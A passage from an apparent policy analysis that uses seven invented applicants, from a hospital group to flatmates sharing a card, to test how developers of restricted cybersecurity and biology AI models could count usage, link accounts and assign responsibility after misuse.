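The seven applicants below are invented, and so is the developer's limit of 1,000 sensitive requests a month for each actor. Each applicant wants access to a restricted cybersecurity or biology model. The rules on chips, DNA and money don't govern AI models, so they apply here only by analogy.

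### A hospital group with 40 subsidiaries

One subsidiary employs the group's 25 security staff, and the other 39 run hospitals.

If the security subsidiary applies for Daybreak, OpenAI vets that company and not the hospitals. The subsidiary's staff can get access, but the terms leave it unclear whether work on the hospitals' networks counts as internal. If all 40 companies apply separately, no published rule counts their requests together, so the group could send 40,000 a month.

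Under the chip caps, all 40 would share one allowance, an average of 25 requests each. A hospital in Porto could use it up before one in Lisbon had sent a request.

The financial rules depend more on how the group works. The futures rule adds up the use of companies with a common owner unless they operate independently. Banks instead presume that separate companies are independent, but shared staff can help overcome that presumption. Both rules point towards a single total here because one team does the security work for everyone. If each hospital had its own team and kept its results to itself, both would point towards separate totals.

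None of these rules automatically extends a ban from one subsidiary to the rest. But if OpenAI suspended the security subsidiary, all 39 hospitals would lose the benefit of the tool anyway.

### A visiting scholar paid by another institution

A South Korean virologist spends a year at a Boston university on a temporary visa, while her university in Seoul pays her salary.

The first June letter would have barred her from both Claude models because of her nationality. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out whether foreign nationals could reach the models "directly or indirectly", so the Boston university would have needed to check more than the names on its own accounts.

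The second letter exempted listed organisations and their foreign employees. The scholar wasn't an employee of the Boston university, so the letter, read literally, would not have given her access to Mythos 5 even if the university had been listed. A Korean colleague employed by the university could have used it in that case.

Anthropic's regional rules would let her use Claude because she lives and works in a supported country. She might face closer checks than other users, since Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts and security research programmes. It found that these were among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

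A DNA supplier would care more about who supervises her work than about who pays her. The biosafety officer in Boston could confirm her project, and the officer in Seoul probably couldn't. OpenAI's biology programme, which is for researchers at approved organisations, also seems to fit the Boston university better. OpenAI's cybersecurity contract is less clear because it covers a customer's "personnel" without defining the term.

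If she uses the Boston university's account, a developer that counts by organisation will add her requests to that university's total. The published rules don't settle whether a ban on her should affect either university.

### A security consultancy working for clients

The consultancy has 12 testers and 30 clients, and sends 100 requests a month for each client.

OpenAI's standard Daybreak terms probably exclude the consultancy, because it sells security services to others. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) doesn't categorically prohibit any line of business, so the consultancy could use the ordinary Claude models if it followed the other rules. Anthropic would still have to select the consultancy before it could use Mythos 5.

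The policy defines "users" as everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's services. That covers the consultancy's testers, but not a client who only reads their report. A company that Anthropic would refuse because of its owners might therefore hire the consultancy and receive much of what Claude found. Anthropic could object that the consultancy was acting for an excluded company, but the definition of a user doesn't determine whether that objection is valid.

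The cash-reporting rule would cover the client, because it adds up what people do themselves and what others do on their behalf. If a client's own staff send 950 requests and the consultancy sends 100 for that client, the client's total is 1,050. The consultancy's total across all its clients is 3,000. The same 100 requests count in both totals. This is reasonable for triggering a review, but adding the totals together would overstate use. The developer would also need to know which client each request was for, and clients may not want to be named.

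Suppose a client lies about owning a network, and the consultancy attacks a stranger's server. Under OpenAI's contract, an approved consultancy would be responsible because the requests came from its credentials. If OpenAI suspended the consultancy, it could no longer use the tool for its other 29 clients. The client who lied might have no OpenAI account to suspend.

### A cloud platform that resells access

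The platform has 500 customers, who each send 100 requests a month. If the developer counts the platform as one actor, ten customers use up its allowance and the other 490 get nothing. If it counts each customer separately, nobody comes near the limit, but one laboratory could evade it by spreading its requests across 20 customer accounts.

OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access. It allows sales through Amazon, but OpenAI must approve every customer. The platform could therefore offer Daybreak only under a similar arrangement.

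Anthropic permits authorised resellers, and according to Kommersant its ownership rule extends to their customers. The platform might qualify while some of its customers don't. Commerce's 2024 proposal for cloud computing would have left a foreign reseller to check those customers itself.

The policy's general wording doesn't determine when a platform should lose access for what a customer did. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn a user or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" their access. Users include a platform's customers and the people who use those customers' products, so Anthropic could act against any of them.

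An unauthorised reseller is harder to classify because an identity check might reveal who opened the account, but it wouldn't identify the customers who wrote the requests.

### A 50/50 joint venture with one restricted owner

A Dutch company makes medical scanners. A German manufacturer owns half of it and a Chinese manufacturer owns the other half. The Chinese owner isn't on any US government list.

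The venture passes Anthropic's percentage test, so its admission depends on whether the owners' agreement gives the Chinese owner control. Its Dutch engineers don't help its case, because according to Kommersant the staff's citizenship and location make no difference.

Commerce's affiliates rule doesn't affect this venture, because its Chinese owner isn't on Commerce's lists. If Commerce listed that owner, suppliers would need licences to send the venture certain American technology whenever the rule was in force. The listing wouldn't change the venture's ownership under Anthropic's test.

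OpenAI has published no ownership test for Daybreak. It could admit the venture after a business check, or refuse it for reasons it doesn't have to disclose.

It is also unclear whose use to add to the venture's. The chip caps assume that every company has one ultimate parent, but the venture doesn't. Under the futures rule, each owner would count all of the venture's use, unless the companies operated independently. If the venture sent 600 requests and the German owner sent 500, the German owner's total would be 1,100, which is over the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published a rule on whether the venture should lose access if they ban the German owner.

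### One person with a personal and an employer account

A security researcher sends 600 requests a month from a personal account and 600 from an account at work.

OpenAI can approve both accounts, and its published Daybreak rules don't add their use together. The cash rule would count 1,200 requests if the developer knew that one person had sent them all, and the employer's total would include 600 of them. A personhood credential would also produce a total of 1,200, but only if both accounts required it. If the employer alone vouched for the work account, the credential would provide no information about that account.

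Anthropic would have trouble making the link from identity documents. Its checks cover individual plans but not members of Team and Enterprise accounts, so it might have a passport for the personal account and nothing to compare it with.

If the researcher removes the required hardware key from the personal account, OpenAI can withdraw Blue, but it says the ordinary ChatGPT account and its chats remain. Access through an employer has separate requirements, so the researcher could presumably keep using Daybreak at work, which makes sense when the only problem is a missing key. If the researcher had used the personal account to attack someone, most people would expect OpenAI to look at the work account too, but the published guidance has no rule for this.

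Suspending the employer would be harder to justify. Under Anthropic's terms, an organisation may monitor and control a user's account, which is a good reason to hold an employer responsible for the accounts it manages. But an employer has no such control over its staff's personal accounts.

### Two unrelated people with one address and one card

A nurse and a doctoral student rent rooms in the same flat. The student pays for a model subscription with the nurse's card and repays her in cash. The nurse sends 700 requests a month for an online security course, and the student sends 500 for a thesis.

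Shared payment methods helped Anthropic link DeepSeek's accounts, and the flatmates share a card and a network address. A provider that required two kinds of evidence would still link them, because both matches have the same innocent cause. It would count 1,200 requests and might ban the nurse for something the student did.

Under the cash rule, the card makes the nurse look like the person behind both accounts, although she gets nothing from the student's work. The rule for investors who act together would treat the nurse and the student as separate, because they have no common plan. Personhood credentials would also correctly count them as two people, each with an allowance, but would do the same if the flatmates worked for one laboratory and had divided a job between them.

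Anthropic hasn't published how many matches it needs before it bans an account. Its policy lets it act on suspicion. This is understandable when thousands of accounts are involved, but it gives the nurse no standard for challenging a mistake.

### A layered definition

The following definition combines parts of these rules. It is a way of testing them and not an established standard.

1. A named person answers for each credential. If software uses the credential, this is the person responsible for the software.
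2. An organisation answers for the people whose work it supervises, even if somebody else pays them.
3. The developer adds up the use of affiliates and other partners when it has evidence of control or a shared purpose.
4. Matching behaviour, payments or networks lead to a review, not an automatic ban.

After misuse, the developer would suspend the person responsible first. It would suspend the organisation only if the organisation took part, ignored warnings or failed to supervise its staff.

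| Applicant | Whose use counts together | Who loses access after misuse | How well it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | All 40 subsidiaries | The employee, and a subsidiary that took part | Well for the shared security team, badly for independent hospitals |
| Visiting scholar | The scholar and the Boston university | The scholar | Well, unless she also works on a project for Seoul |
| Consultancy | The consultancy and each client, one job at a time | The tester or the client, depending on who was at fault | Only if the developer knows the clients |
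| Cloud platform | Unclear | Unclear | Badly |
| Joint venture | The venture and an owner that shares a project with it | The employee, then the venture if it took part | Leaves admission undecided |
| Person with two accounts | Both accounts | The person, on both accounts | Well, if the employer names its users |
| Flatmates | Nobody, after a review | Only the one who broke the rules | Well, if the review is competent |

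The hospital group shows that common control is too broad a test for combining use. The parent controls every subsidiary, so the 39 hospitals would have to share 1,000 requests even if they had separate security teams. The developer could adapt the futures exemption and give a hospital its own allowance if that hospital keeps its team, systems and results separate. That would solve most of the problem, but someone would have to verify the separation.

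A shared purpose can also link too many parties. The consultancy shares a purpose with each of its 30 clients, but the clients share nothing with one another. If the developer treated everyone linked through the consultancy as one actor, it would group all 30 clients together because they had hired the same firm. The developer therefore has to count each job separately, which means the consultancy must name its clients to get access.

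The cloud platform doesn't supervise its customers, and they usually aren't its affiliates. To cover them, the definition would also have to require the platform to pass on a verified identity, or at least a stable code, for each customer. An honest platform could do this fairly easily, but one that secretly belonged to a laboratory, like the one Anthropic says MiniMax set up, could invent as many customers as it liked.

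The definition can establish who is responsible for the joint venture, but not whether a half-Chinese company should have the model, which depends on the danger the developer wants to prevent. The same problem arises for the scholar if a government restricts access by nationality, because her supervisor's willingness to answer for her doesn't change her nationality.

The researcher with two accounts is easier to handle, but users would lose some privacy. Employers would have to give the developer their users' names, including those of people who never do anything suspicious. A developer could reduce this loss of privacy by using a shared pseudonym, if the same issuer had checked the person behind both accounts.

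Reviews protect the flatmates only if false matches are rare. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a false-match rate of one in a billion produced about 500 wrong links. If each review takes 20 minutes, one analyst would need about 167 hours to check them, or about a month of full-time work. At a rate of one in a million, the 500,000 wrong links would keep more than 80 analysts busy for a year. The developer would probably start skimming the cases, and the nurse would lose much of her protection.

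A review also gives a real campaign more time, and even one day's delay can matter against an operation as large as Alibaba's. The developer could cap linked accounts at 100 requests a day while it investigated. The nurse, who averages about 23 a day, might never notice. The cap would slow a campaign like Alibaba's at its busiest, but not one spread as thinly as Moonshot's.
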